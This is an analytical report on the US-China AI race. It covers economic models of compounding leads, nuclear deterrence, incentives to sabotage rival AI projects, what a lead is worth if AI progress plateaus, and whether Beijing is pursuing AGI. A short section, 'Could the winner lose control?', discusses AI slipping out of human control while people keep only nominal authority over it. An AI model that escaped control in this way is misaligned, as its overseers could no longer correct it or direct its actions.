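A decisive advantage would have to come from the third phase. If the lag stayed at seven months, that phase would last about seven months. If both countries' research accelerated at the same time, it could last only about two months. In two months, a country might break into its rival's networks, but it could hardly rebuild its own industry.

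### Can an economic lead compound?

The economic mechanism could still produce dominance over a longer period if the lead fed on itself. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, modelled when this would happen. In the simplest case, where neither country is short of hardware and the initial head start has ended, the central equations reduce to

dx/dt = β · z − a · x

dz/dt = ρ · x − b · z

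Here x is the technology gap between the two countries and z is the gap in how widely they use AI. Wider use provides experience that improves the technology at rate β, and better technology leads to wider use at rate ρ. Imitation and other kinds of catching up close the technology gap at rate a and the usage gap at rate b.

The lead grows by itself if β · ρ is greater than a · b, and otherwise fades. Suppose a and b are both 0.2, so a · b is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If they are both 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the leader pulls away. In an intelligence explosion, a is negative, which means a larger technology gap makes the leader improve faster. The lead then grows even if wider use contributes nothing.

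Sytsma's full model adds hardware and capital. He ran 4,000 simulations with widely varying assumptions and head starts of 3 to 24 months. In about half of them, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and 96% of those runs included an intelligence explosion. The two countries converged in about a fifth of all runs, whether the head start was short or long. A longer head start made the eventual gap larger, but it hardly affected whether the gap kept growing.

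These shares are not probabilities of dominance, because they depend on which rates for technology Sytsma sampled. He drew the rate evenly from a range in which about five-eighths of the values produce an intelligence explosion. His figures imply that nearly 80% of the runs with an explosion reached the hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the others. The model does suggest that a self-reinforcing lead in technology matters far more than a few extra months at the start.

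In the model, the hundredfold gap took about ten years on average to appear, even in an intelligence explosion. The model leaves out wars, alliances and loss of control, and over ten years the follower would have many chances to respond in ways it does not capture.

If AI can do most work, a country's capacity to run it will matter to its economy much as its labour force does today, thezvi notes in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*. A country with many more chips could therefore be far richer than another with an equally good model, without dominating it.

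### Nuclear weapons and the limits of force

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not overturn nuclear deterrence. He thinks it would give no country a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear weapons in a first strike, or a perfect defence against those that survived. Nobody could test a first strike under realistic conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move weapons at random, disconnect its systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver its weapons.

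Even a nearly perfect attack could leave some warheads intact. Suppose the defender has 300 warheads and an attack has a 99% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying them all is 0.99^300, or about 5%, and on average three survive. For a 95% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.98% for each warhead.

This assumes that each warhead survives or fails independently. A cyberattack on the command system could disable many at once, which is one of the possibilities believers in a decisive advantage have in mind. But the attacker would be risking its own cities on a weapon it had never used, and its leader would need much better evidence than a high benchmark score to take that risk.

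Mateusz gives other reasons to doubt that superior power means control. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but did not get the political results it wanted. Modern countries have not established lasting contact with the people of North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, who have Stone Age technology. This last example is weak, because outsiders have little to gain there and could easily use force if they were willing to kill the inhabitants. But it does show that the value of an advantage depends on what its holder is willing to do.

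A lead could still be very valuable without being decisive. It might protect American networks, make victory in a conventional war more likely or strengthen the United States' position in negotiations. If Fearon is right, there are limits to what the leading country could force a nuclear power to accept, but his argument applies much less to countries without nuclear weapons.

### Why a decisive lead invites attack

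If a lead would be decisive, the country that expects to lose has a strong incentive to stop the other. Mateusz cites *The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, which argues that racing for superintelligence is self-defeating. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally. Under those assumptions, the rival would attack before the race was over.

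A state that thinks this way would find an attack worthwhile if

s · p · D > C

where s is the chance that the attack stops the rival, p is the chance that the rival's lead would become decisive, D is the harm of being dominated and C is the cost of attacking, including retaliation. If domination would be ten times as bad as the cost of an attack and the attack has a 50% chance of working, it is worthwhile when p is above 20%. An attack that starts a nuclear war could cost as much as domination or more, so it would almost never be worthwhile. Covert sabotage is cheaper and therefore more tempting.

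Whether a state attacks depends on the value of p that its leaders believe. Karl Mueller points out in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that a state might attack because it fears a breakthrough that is technically impossible. He describes three ways to prevent such attacks. A state can hide and protect its AI facilities, which lowers s. It can threaten retaliation, which raises C. It can also offer transparency and shared technology so that its rival has less to fear. Threats work poorly against covert sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish.

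In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang suggest that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If any state made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. This threat should deter states from trying. Hendrycks and his co-authors think MAIM already describes the situation, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

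Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival reaches a goal that may be invisible from outside, whereas a nuclear power retaliates after an attack that everyone can see. Stokes warns that AGI could arrive without a clear threshold. If AI progressed at three times today's pace, three-month-old intelligence about a rival would miss about 11 ECI points of progress, compared with about 4 now.

Acting early would also matter more if progress accelerated. Sytsma tested what happened when the follower tried to restrict the leader's chips, infrastructure and learning after the leader's income had reached five times its own. A strong effort prevented the hundredfold gap in only about 12% of runs with an intelligence explosion, compared with 93% of runs without one. Earlier action worked better. These measures are economic, but if sabotage follows the same pattern, a state that waited for clear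 evidence might act too late for sabotage to help.

American strategists are considering attacks too. CNAS recommends that the government test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. Stokes includes military strikes on data centres among the options to study. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, considers such strikes reckless because they could start a war between two nuclear powers. Iran has already attacked data centres, bombing Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026.

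Experts disagree about whether faster progress would make this danger worse. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is a long period of uncertainty before AGI, when states may misjudge each other, so a faster and more transparent race could be safer. Miles Brundage argues that speed is dangerous because it leads competitors to neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on transparency, which seems unlikely in a race where secret models become more valuable every month.

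The danger would remain even if a decisive advantage were impossible. Mateusz expects a race could then lead to a stand-off like the Cold War, in which both countries had more powerful weapons and neither was safer than before.

### Could the winner lose control?

A lead is worth little if its holder cannot control the AI that provides it. Mateusz quotes a critic who calls the competition a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either finishes, unlike an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser. thezvi adds that people could keep formal authority over AI systems but be unable to use it in practice, so they would still appear to be in control after losing it. He also points out that rivalry gives states and other competitors a reason to accept this risk.

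How much this reduces the value of winning depends on the odds. If losing control would be ten times as bad as winning would be good, winning is worth the risk only when the chance of losing control is below one in eleven. Racing faster may raise both the chance of winning and the chance of losing control.

Refusing to race would not remove the risk if China continued alone. Anthropic argues that a large lead makes AI safer, because closely matched laboratories feel pressure to release models without enough testing. On this view, the best use of a lead is to give the leader time to be careful. But if the leader paused for seven months while China followed the same path at three times today's pace, China would close the entire 26-point gap.

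## What would a lead be worth if progress levelled off?

If AI progress levelled off, a seven-month American lead would lose most of its value within about a year, provided China could reach the same level. The United States would still have more chips to run its models on. Beyond that, the advantage would go to the country that used AI more widely and cheaply, and it is unclear which that would be.

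### How a plateau shrinks the gap

The seven-month lag equals about 9 ECI points today. If the leader's progress slowed to 3 points a year and the lag stayed at seven months, the gap would gradually shrink to less than 2 points. If American models stopped improving and Chinese models kept gaining 15 points a year, China would catch up in about seven months.

How far the lead would shrink depends on which country slows down, and when. If the method reaches its limit, the leader slows down first, whereas a worldwide shortage of money or chips could slow both countries at once. The table shows where the two countries would stand a year after growth fell from 15 points a year to 3.

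| Who slows down | Capability gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country | 9 points | 7 months |
| Each country on reaching the same level | 2 points | 7 months |
| Both countries on the same day | 9 points | 17 months |
| Only China | 21 points | 17 months |

In the third row, the American lead in months more than doubles even though American models are no further ahead, because China needs five times as long to make the same gains.

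The scenario in the last row could happen if China hit its limits first. Gradient Flow's *China’s AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them* argues that chip shortages slow each round of improvement at Chinese labs. It also finds that the American lead in coding agents is large and does not appear to be closing.

A shortage of chips would delay China less if the best American model stopped improving. Suppose training that model takes 16 times as much compute as a Chinese laboratory has. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, the laboratory could match the model after about two and a half years without any new chips (log 16 / log 3). If the requirement halved every two months, as MIRI's estimate of catch-up progress suggests, catching up would take eight months. Copying the model through distillation would also be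 easier, because a laboratory could spend years collecting data from it while it was still the best.

### Inventing a technology and using it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that great powers rise by spreading new technologies through their economies, and that inventing them first matters much less. His theory concerns general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers, which keep improving, have uses in most industries and make other inventions more useful. To benefit from one, a country needs many ordinary engineers who can adapt it to particular jobs. Ding calls the education and training systems that produce these engineers "skill infrastructure".

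One of his cases is the US-Japan rivalry. In the 1980s, Japan excelled in semiconductors, computer hardware and consumer electronics, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. But American companies used computers across far more of the economy. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, they could do so because the country had a broad supply of software engineers and computer scientists. American productivity boomed in the 1990s, and Japan never caught up.

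*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) includes several objections to Ding's argument and his replies. David Kang thinks Japan was too small. By his count, it had about a third of the American population, so it would have needed three times the American income per person to match the American economy. China has four times the American population, so it needs only a quarter of the income per person. Ding answers that Japan's economy reached 71% of the size of America's in the early 1990s, while China's is at about 65% now.

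Ding's figures show that Japan was a serious rival, but Kang is right that China could adopt AI less thoroughly than the United States and still end up with the larger economy.

Daniel Drezner objects that the theory works mainly in hindsight, because nobody can reliably tell in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose. He adds that the benefits can take decades to appear, which is longer than most governments plan for. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI might be a special case because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. If AI could adapt itself to each new job, a country would need fewer trained people. The models of late 2026 can do some of this work, but they still need people to direct and check them, so a country would still need skilled workers if AI stalled at this level.

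Ding's theory does not imply that China would win. In his 2024 book, he concludes that the United States is better placed to develop the skills AI requires. On a Future of Life Institute podcast, he said that China ranks much higher on measures of innovation than on measures of diffusion, such as the use of cloud computing.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also expect AI's effects to depend on how fast people adopt it. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change most of society. They distinguish between improving AI methods, turning them into useful products, and getting people to adopt those products. Each stage has its own obstacles, and a better model removes only some of them. A bank, for example, may still have to reorganise work that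 it has done the same way for years.

Electricity was slow to spread for similar reasons. In a 2023 essay, Schneider and Mittelsteadt quote Ding's estimate that more than five decades passed before key innovations in electricity significantly changed manufacturing productivity. Companies first had to rearrange factories and retrain workers, and other inventors had to develop the steam turbine before power stations could supply whole regions.

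If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a seven-month lead is worth little even while AI keeps improving, because neither country can put new abilities to use as fast as its laboratories produce them. Their argument seems more convincing for hospitals and factories than for software, because AI companies already let AI write most of their code and hackers don't need a regulator's approval to use it.

### Adoption, factories and electricity

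Surveys disagree about which country uses AI more. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares three of them.

| Survey | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024: organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025: organisations using AI (Greater China and North America) | 56% | 57% |
| Microsoft, November 2025: working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

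Microsoft's percentages imply that China has more AI users than the United States, about 150 million compared with 58 million, although a larger share of Americans use AI. All three surveys are at least a year old, and none measures how much AI raises people's output.

The United States has a clear lead in cloud computing, which lets companies use AI without buying their own servers. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have more than half of the world market for cloud infrastructure, and CSIS thinks China's low use of the cloud makes it harder for AI to spread quickly there.

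China leads in factory automation, with about 2.03 million robots in operation in 2024 compared with 394,000 in the United States. That is five times as many, but only about 30% more per person. Most factory robots repeat programmed movements, so these figures reflect China's industrial strength more than its use of AI. Still, having so many robots, and companies that know how to install and maintain them, gives China more places to use better software once it exists.

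China also generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, points out that China generates less per person and that industry uses almost two-thirds of its electricity. Cheap electricity helps China run less efficient chips, but it can't make up for a shortage of chips.

Chips would be the main American advantage during a plateau. StationLM's *Jordan Schneider Thinks the Real AI Race Is About Compute, Not Models* (2026), a podcast summary, reports that Schneider puts China's disadvantage in chip production at 10- to 12-fold. American companies could therefore run many more copies of their models, even if Chinese models were equally good.

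The value of those copies depends on the work. A factory that makes 10,000 parts a day needs only enough AI to inspect 10,000 parts, while a search for new medicines or software flaws can use far more. As AI software becomes more efficient, China could do more work like factory inspection with the chips it has, but it would remain at a disadvantage in those searches.

### Cheap models and open weights

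During a plateau, customers would have less reason to pay extra for the leading laboratories' models, because cheaper ones would soon be about as good. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* cites Mozilla's finding that the cost of GPT-4-level performance has already fallen from about $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in three years.

Low prices help Chinese labs abroad. The Wire China's *Surrounding American AI from the South* (2026) quotes a researcher in Jakarta who says Indonesian developers consider Claude the better model but "will always pick the cheapest one".

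Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, also account for a growing share of business use. Companies in the September survey reported by Bloomberg Opinion expected these models' share of their tokens to rise from more than a third to 41% within a year. The software company Databricks recorded a faster rise among its customers, from 7.3% of tokens in July 2026 to 30.9% in November (Blake, 2026, *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*).

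Open-weight models' share of spending is much smaller than their share of use. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports that Vercel, a company that gives developers access to many models through one service, found that open-weight models handled 56% of tokens in August but accounted for only 14% of spending. By September, the figures were 71% and 23%, according to Banyan Hill. In both months, closed models cost about eight times as much per token on average. Many customers evidently still think the best models are worth paying for, but a long plateau would make the higher price harder to justify.

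The telecommunications company AT&T shows how a business can do without the best general model. It processes 45 billion tokens a day, so small differences in price add up. Infostart's *Meginoghat a nagy AI-cégek egyeduralma?* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that AT&T runs about 40% of its AI work on open models and aims for 70% within a year. AT&T trains these models further on its own data and finds that they match or outperform closed models on its tasks.

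Some businesses find the switch harder. In Mozilla's survey of developers at large companies, 73% of teams using closed models had put them into regular operation, compared with 57% of teams using open ones. @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026) reports that Mozilla attributes the gap to a lack of operating tools and trust rather than to the models' abilities. This fits Ding's theory, since a free model is of little use to a company whose staff can't run and maintain it.

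China's market share depends heavily on the measure used. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* reports that in the week to 3 December, Chinese laboratories supplied 73% of the tokens on OpenRouter, another service that connects developers to many models, and American ones 19%. But American models had 81% of the market for app downloads in the third quarter of 2026. OpenRouter makes it easy to compare prices and switch models, so it probably attracts customers who care about cost. Large companies often buy directly from a laboratory or a cloud provider, and OpenRouter's figures don't include those purchases.

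Developers who build their own models now usually start from Chinese ones. Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* reports that about 70% of modified models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, are built on Chinese ones. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reports in *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* that Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 3 billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's open models. Automated systems may download the same model many times, so the number of users is far smaller.

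A popular open-weight model also benefits countries other than the one that made it. Airbnb uses Qwen in its customer service, and CSIS notes that some of America's success in adopting AI may therefore come from Chinese models. If a plateau made these models as good as any others, American companies could run them on American chips and keep most of the economic benefit.

### Would China come out ahead?

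In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin argues that once good models are cheap and plentiful, the advantage moves to whoever uses them best. Graylin, an Asia Society fellow who has spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, thinks scale and cost already favour China. Chinese laboratories sell models that perform within a few percent of the best American ones for about a tenth of the price. ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, has more than 100 million daily users, and China installs 54% of the world's new industrial robots. Graylin thinks China is collecting smaller but more reliable gains from "good enough" AI while the United States pursues superintelligence.

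Graylin puts the gap between the best US and Chinese models at only two to three months, which is shorter than most estimates. The difference would matter if progress continued, but during a long plateau China would have time to close even a seven-month gap.

Qian disagrees with such arguments. In December 2026, she argued that many claims about Chinese advantages mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities and a few examples for the whole picture. For example, some prominent Chinese researchers have returned home from the United States, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic, and Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American salaries.

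Qian disputes the claim that China's surveillance system and control of the internet give it better data, arguing that only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese and that Chinese platforms such as WeChat keep their data from competitors. Laboratories in both countries therefore train on much the same text, most of it Western. The specialised data used in later training matters more now, and China's industry for producing it is much less developed than America's.

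Many of Graylin's figures fail Qian's test. Robots and researchers are resources, and a plan to spread AI through industry is an ambition. The number of Doubao users is closer to a result, but it does not show whether AI has made Chinese workers more productive. The American figures have the same weakness, because access to the cloud is also a resource.

However, Qian asks whether these advantages would let China overtake the United States during a deliberate slowdown, which might last only months. A plateau could last for years, giving China time to make more chips and memory, which would make its electricity much more valuable. China could also train more people to use AI, though the United States could do the same.

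Both countries would also have economic problems. According to CSIS, the American economy grew by only 0.1% in the first half of 2025, excluding spending on data centres and similar equipment. If a plateau ended that spending, the United States could face a recession while losing its technological lead. China's subsidies encourage so many companies to enter an industry that competition drives down their profits. The total profits of its electric-vehicle industry, for example, fell by a third between 2017 and 2024.

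China would therefore probably gain on the United States during a plateau, because the United States would lose much of its clearest advantage. China is far less certain to move ahead. That would depend on whether it could make enough chips and whether Ding is right that China is worse at spreading technology than at inventing it.

### What would still be at stake

AI that never improved beyond its late-2026 level would still be dangerous in a conflict, most obviously in cyberspace. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a forecast by the think tank IAPS that China will have a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos by February 2027. A co-founder of Zhipu predicted that China would have one before the end of 2026. If the first Chinese model of this kind had open weights, criminals could use it too.

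A plateau might eventually help defenders. A model that has stopped improving can find only a limited number of flaws in a given program, so developers who search first can fix much of what an attacker with a similar model would find. But users also have to install those fixes, and many hospitals and power stations rely on old software that they rarely update. Until they update it, even a lead of a few months could let an attacker enter networks and stay there.

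Armed forces, too, have yet to absorb existing AI. Graylin says that certifying a model for American national-security work can take more than a year, and cites reports that American officers planned recent operations in Iran with a 20-month-old version of Claude. That delay is almost three times the seven-month American lead. If models had stopped improving in December 2026, an army with the same delay would not start using the final models until August 2028.

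Graylin believes that China can put models into service faster because the government already reviews them before release, but this is doubtful. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told ChinaTalk that companies spend most of their time on this review dealing with political and social content, and a model that avoids forbidden subjects isn't necessarily reliable enough to choose a target.

Surveillance depends more on cost than on having the best model. China has 1.1 billion internet users. If each wrote 2,000 tokens a day, a model would have to process 2.2 trillion tokens a day. At $0.40 per million tokens, that would cost about $880,000 a day, or $320 million a year. The volume would be less than a tenth of OpenRouter's daily average in early October, when models on the platform processed 172 trillion tokens in a week, according to Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take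 top five positions*.

Such a system would make many mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each day, the police would receive 1.1 million false alarms. But they could use a stronger model to check the flagged messages, or monitor only people they were already interested in. Any government that can obtain the messages could do this with current technology.

Other countries would still have to decide whose AI to rely on. On 12 June 2026, an American export order required Anthropic to stop offering Claude Fable 5 to foreigners. @IT reports that the company could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Noema's *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power* quotes a claim that many countries are considering open-weight models because nobody can take them away.

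Even some American allies now build on Chinese models. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model at its launch in March, is based on DeepSeek V3, though the Japanese government helped pay for it. Singapore's flagship model is based on Qwen. Beijing has since proposed export controls on AI. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke thinks Beijing is making clear that it could stop the flow of new models.

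That threat would be weaker during a plateau. A country that had already downloaded a good model could keep using it for years without falling far behind, so it would lose little if China withheld the next one. But countries would still have to buy chips to expand their use of AI and to replace those that wear out. The United States and its allies would keep that source of influence until China could export enough competitive chips of its own.

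## Is China racing to AGI?

China's central government is probably not racing to AGI. It focuses mostly on using AI throughout the economy and making its own chips. But several leading Chinese companies say they want to build AGI, and the state funds research that could lead to it. Beijing could also start racing if it came to expect a takeoff, though a chip shortage would slow it down.

### What Beijing says it wants

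Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). He thinks they want a general-purpose technology that will improve many industries and services. His main examples are a national AI plan from 2017 and the more recent "AI Plus" initiative, which both aim to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, scientific research, education and government services.

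Beijing's economic targets fit this account. According to RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), the government wants AI to be a $100 billion industry by 2030 and to add more than $1 trillion of value in other industries. More than 90% of the expected gain would therefore come from using AI rather than selling it.

The 15th five-year plan, which guides Chinese policy through 2030, prioritises "embodied AI", meaning AI in robots, vehicles and other machines that act in the physical world. The plan also mentions AGI, and Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026) quotes a phrase from it about exploring paths towards developing AGI. The plan's language on semiconductors is much stronger. Kyle Chan notes that it calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls.

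An article in China-US Focus claims that China's strategic documents do not explicitly mention AGI. Translation may explain why analysts disagree about this, because the Chinese term can mean either AGI or simply "general AI", a system with many uses. High Capacity, Kyle Chan's newsletter, examined the city of Beijing's measures to promote this kind of AI and found ordinary support for computing infrastructure, data, models and applications. How often officials use the term is therefore weak evidence of whether China is racing to AGI.

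Xi Jinping's public statements since his September summit with Donald Trump also emphasise AI's economic use. On 18 November, he told business leaders in Shenzhen that China and its neighbours should deepen cooperation on AI and turn innovation into "growth momentum", according to Gulf News' *Chinese President calls for stronger AI cooperation at APEC CEO Summit 2026* (2026). The next day, in *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026), he urged the region's governments to help bring innovations to market. At the same meeting, Trump called the United States "the world leader in superintelligence", as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports. Xi's emphasis differs sharply from Trump's, but a government racing in secret would probably give speeches much like Xi's.

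### The case that Beijing wants AGI too

Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* rejects the idea that Chinese policy puts applications first. Local governments began AGI pilot projects in 2020, and by April 2025 Shanghai had an official list of AGI's subfields. Xi urged the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. The paper argues that Beijing needs both wide use of AI, which earns money and political support, and frontier research, which frees China from dependence on foreign technology.

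CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, agrees that China is pursuing both. It lists several routes to AGI that the state supports, including large models like DeepSeek's, AI modelled on the brain, systems that connect brains to computers, and embodied AI. CSET's paper *Wuhan's AI Development* goes further, stating that the national government shares DeepSeek's goal of AGI and that China and the United States are racing to build it.

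This evidence shows that parts of the Chinese state take AGI seriously, but not that China is racing to build it. A race would require the government to put AGI ahead of other goals and commit the necessary chips and money. Xi's remark to the Politburo was about AI in general, and governments often fund research without hurrying to finish it.

But the opposite case relies heavily on one analyst, Kyle Chan, who also co-wrote RAND's *Full Stack*. In a separate assessment for CNAS, Jacob Stokes considers four ways to interpret China's approach and concludes that it is a messy, still-developing mix of all four. AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities, but it does not guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley, and it might never do so.

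### What the state pays for

Spending is better evidence of China's priorities than speeches are. RAND describes an $8.2 billion Chinese state fund for AI start-ups, which is less than Anthropic alone spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. China also has a new $138 billion national venture capital fund, with embodied AI among its main targets. Local governments pay for AI laboratories, pilot zones and centres where people operate robots to produce training data.

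Kyle Chan does, however, compare China's effort to build a self-sufficient chip industry to the Manhattan Project. Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese companies supplied about 41% of the country's AI chips in 2025. Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and another Chinese company, Cambricon, plans to deliver 500,000.

The main obstacle is manufacturing. China cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, so its factories have to print each fine layer in several passes on older equipment. This ruins more chips and makes the rest more expensive. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of one of these machines, but commercial use is probably years away.

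China needs more chips whether it wants AGI or just wants to run AI in its factories, so its chip programme is not evidence of which goal matters more to Beijing. The programme does give Beijing the option of racing to AGI later.

The military's aims are less clear. Kyle Chan says China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both defence and attack. But a military can want better cyber weapons and targeting without wanting AGI, so this interest is consistent with China racing to AGI or not.

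### The companies

Chinese companies are much more open about AGI. High Capacity reports that many Chinese AI leaders, including DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng, frequently say they are pursuing it. Kyle Chan adds Alibaba to the list.

Chinese companies have far less money to spend on AI than their American rivals. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, about 37 times Alibaba's yearly figure.

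The Chinese companies therefore put much of their research into saving compute. Moonshot has designed a form of attention that lets a model handle up to a million tokens with much less computation and memory. It also built a Kimi model that stores its weights as 4-bit numbers, which makes the model cheaper to run. Such methods help a company sell cheap AI, but they also help it get closer to AGI with the chips it has.

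The skills that the companies chose to develop are clearer evidence that they are aiming for the frontier. Alibaba's distillation campaign targeted software engineering and other long tasks, and the skills these require are among the most useful for AI research. A Zhipu co-founder also predicted that China would match Anthropic's Mythos by the end of 2026, which suggests that Chinese laboratories measure themselves against the best American models. These companies are racing, but the Chinese state has not given them the resources to compete on equal terms.

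### Could Beijing start a race quickly?

Beijing could speed up its best laboratory by giving it other laboratories' chips. The state is already building a national network to pool computing resources across public and private data centres. If five equally large laboratories combined their chips in one project, it would have five times as much compute as each had before. The Institute for Progress estimates that each doubling of compute gains 3.25 months, so the project would gain about seven and a half months (3.25 × log₂ 5), roughly all of China's current lag.

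The real gain would probably be smaller. Chips of different makes in different cities are hard to use in a single training run, and the labs would have little compute left to serve their customers. Pooling is also a one-time gain, and the United States could respond by pooling its own chips.

A secret project is possible too. Il Quotidiano del Sud reports Stokes's view that AI is in many ways harder to monitor than a nuclear programme, because chips, data centres, electricity and skilled staff all have ordinary civilian uses. But a large secret project would have to take chips from an industry that is already short of them, so outsiders might notice public laboratories releasing models late or turning customers away. Zhipu and Moonshot have reportedly done these things in 2026, but the general chip shortage is a simpler explanation.

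### Belief or adaptation?

China might emphasise using AI because its leaders expect AI progress to level off, or because the country lacks the chips to compete at the frontier. Kyle Chan thinks the emphasis comes from both government priorities and shortages of compute and capital, as he argued earlier in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*.

The timing suggests that scarcity is not the whole explanation. Beijing published its national AI plan in 2017, five years before the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips. American Affairs traces the most influential Chinese view, that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, to Kai-Fu Lee's 2018 book *AI Superpowers*. But the plan and the book came before large language models showed what scaling could do, so they reveal little about what Chinese leaders expect from AI now.

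American Affairs reports that Chinese supporters of embodied AI tend to think that scaling language models will not lead to AGI. Like Yann LeCun, they expect machines to get there by learning from the physical world. Funding for robots may therefore be meant for practical use, for pursuing another route to AGI, or for both. CSET's *China's Embodied AI* finds both motives.

How Chinese companies and officials respond to changes in the supply of chips would help distinguish belief from adaptation.

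| What to watch | If they expect a plateau | If they lack chips |
|---|---|---|
| Use of additional chips | Mostly running models for customers, factories and robots | Mostly larger training runs and experiments |
| Frontier training's share of compute as chip output grows | Stays about the same or falls | Rises |
| Response to a much better American model | Wait and copy it cheaply | Try to get more chips and pool existing ones |

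American policy has created some chances to see what Chinese laboratories do when their chip supply changes. CNAS's *China's AI Rise* (2026) notes that Washington decided earlier in 2026 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. In November, Washington announced tighter limits on advanced AI chips, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين تدعو لتعزيز التعاون الدولي في مجال الذكاء الاصطناعي*. If Chinese laboratories put extra chips into training whenever they can get them, scarcity is the better explanation. But companies may do this against Beijing's wishes, so the test is more informative for state laboratories and government-allocated chips.

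For now, the two explanations probably apply to different groups. The companies say they want AGI and are short of compute, so their focus on efficiency looks like adaptation to the shortage. The government chose to emphasise using AI before chips were scarce, so its policy looks more like a settled preference.

### When waiting pays

A follower that expects a plateau gains by waiting, because someone else pays for the first experiments and they become cheaper to repeat. By Genewein and colleagues' estimates, better algorithms and hardware together cut the cost of training a given level of AI by a factor of about 4.5 each year. A model that costs $1 billion to train today would then cost about $420 million in seven months and $50 million in two years. If the best models didn't improve during those two years, the follower could train an equally good one for a twentieth of the original cost.

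In a takeoff, the same delay could be disastrous. Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman argue in Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that progress towards superintelligence would justify enormous investment at the frontier, whereas bounded and uneven progress would favour spreading the technology.

A simple model shows how chips affect this choice. Racing now is worthwhile if

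q · v · D > K

where q is the chance of a takeoff, v is how much racing would reduce the chance of being left behind in one, D is the harm of being left behind and K is the extra cost of racing. Suppose that D is 50 times K. If racing would reduce the chance of being left behind by 10 percentage points, it is worthwhile when the chance of a takeoff is above 20%. If a shortage of chips cuts that reduction to 2 points, racing only breaks even when a takeoff is certain.

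A Chinese government that expected a takeoff might still choose not to race because it thought it would lose. Its restraint therefore would not prove that it expected a plateau. Nor would it be entirely reassuring, because a state that expected to lose might turn to theft or sabotage instead.

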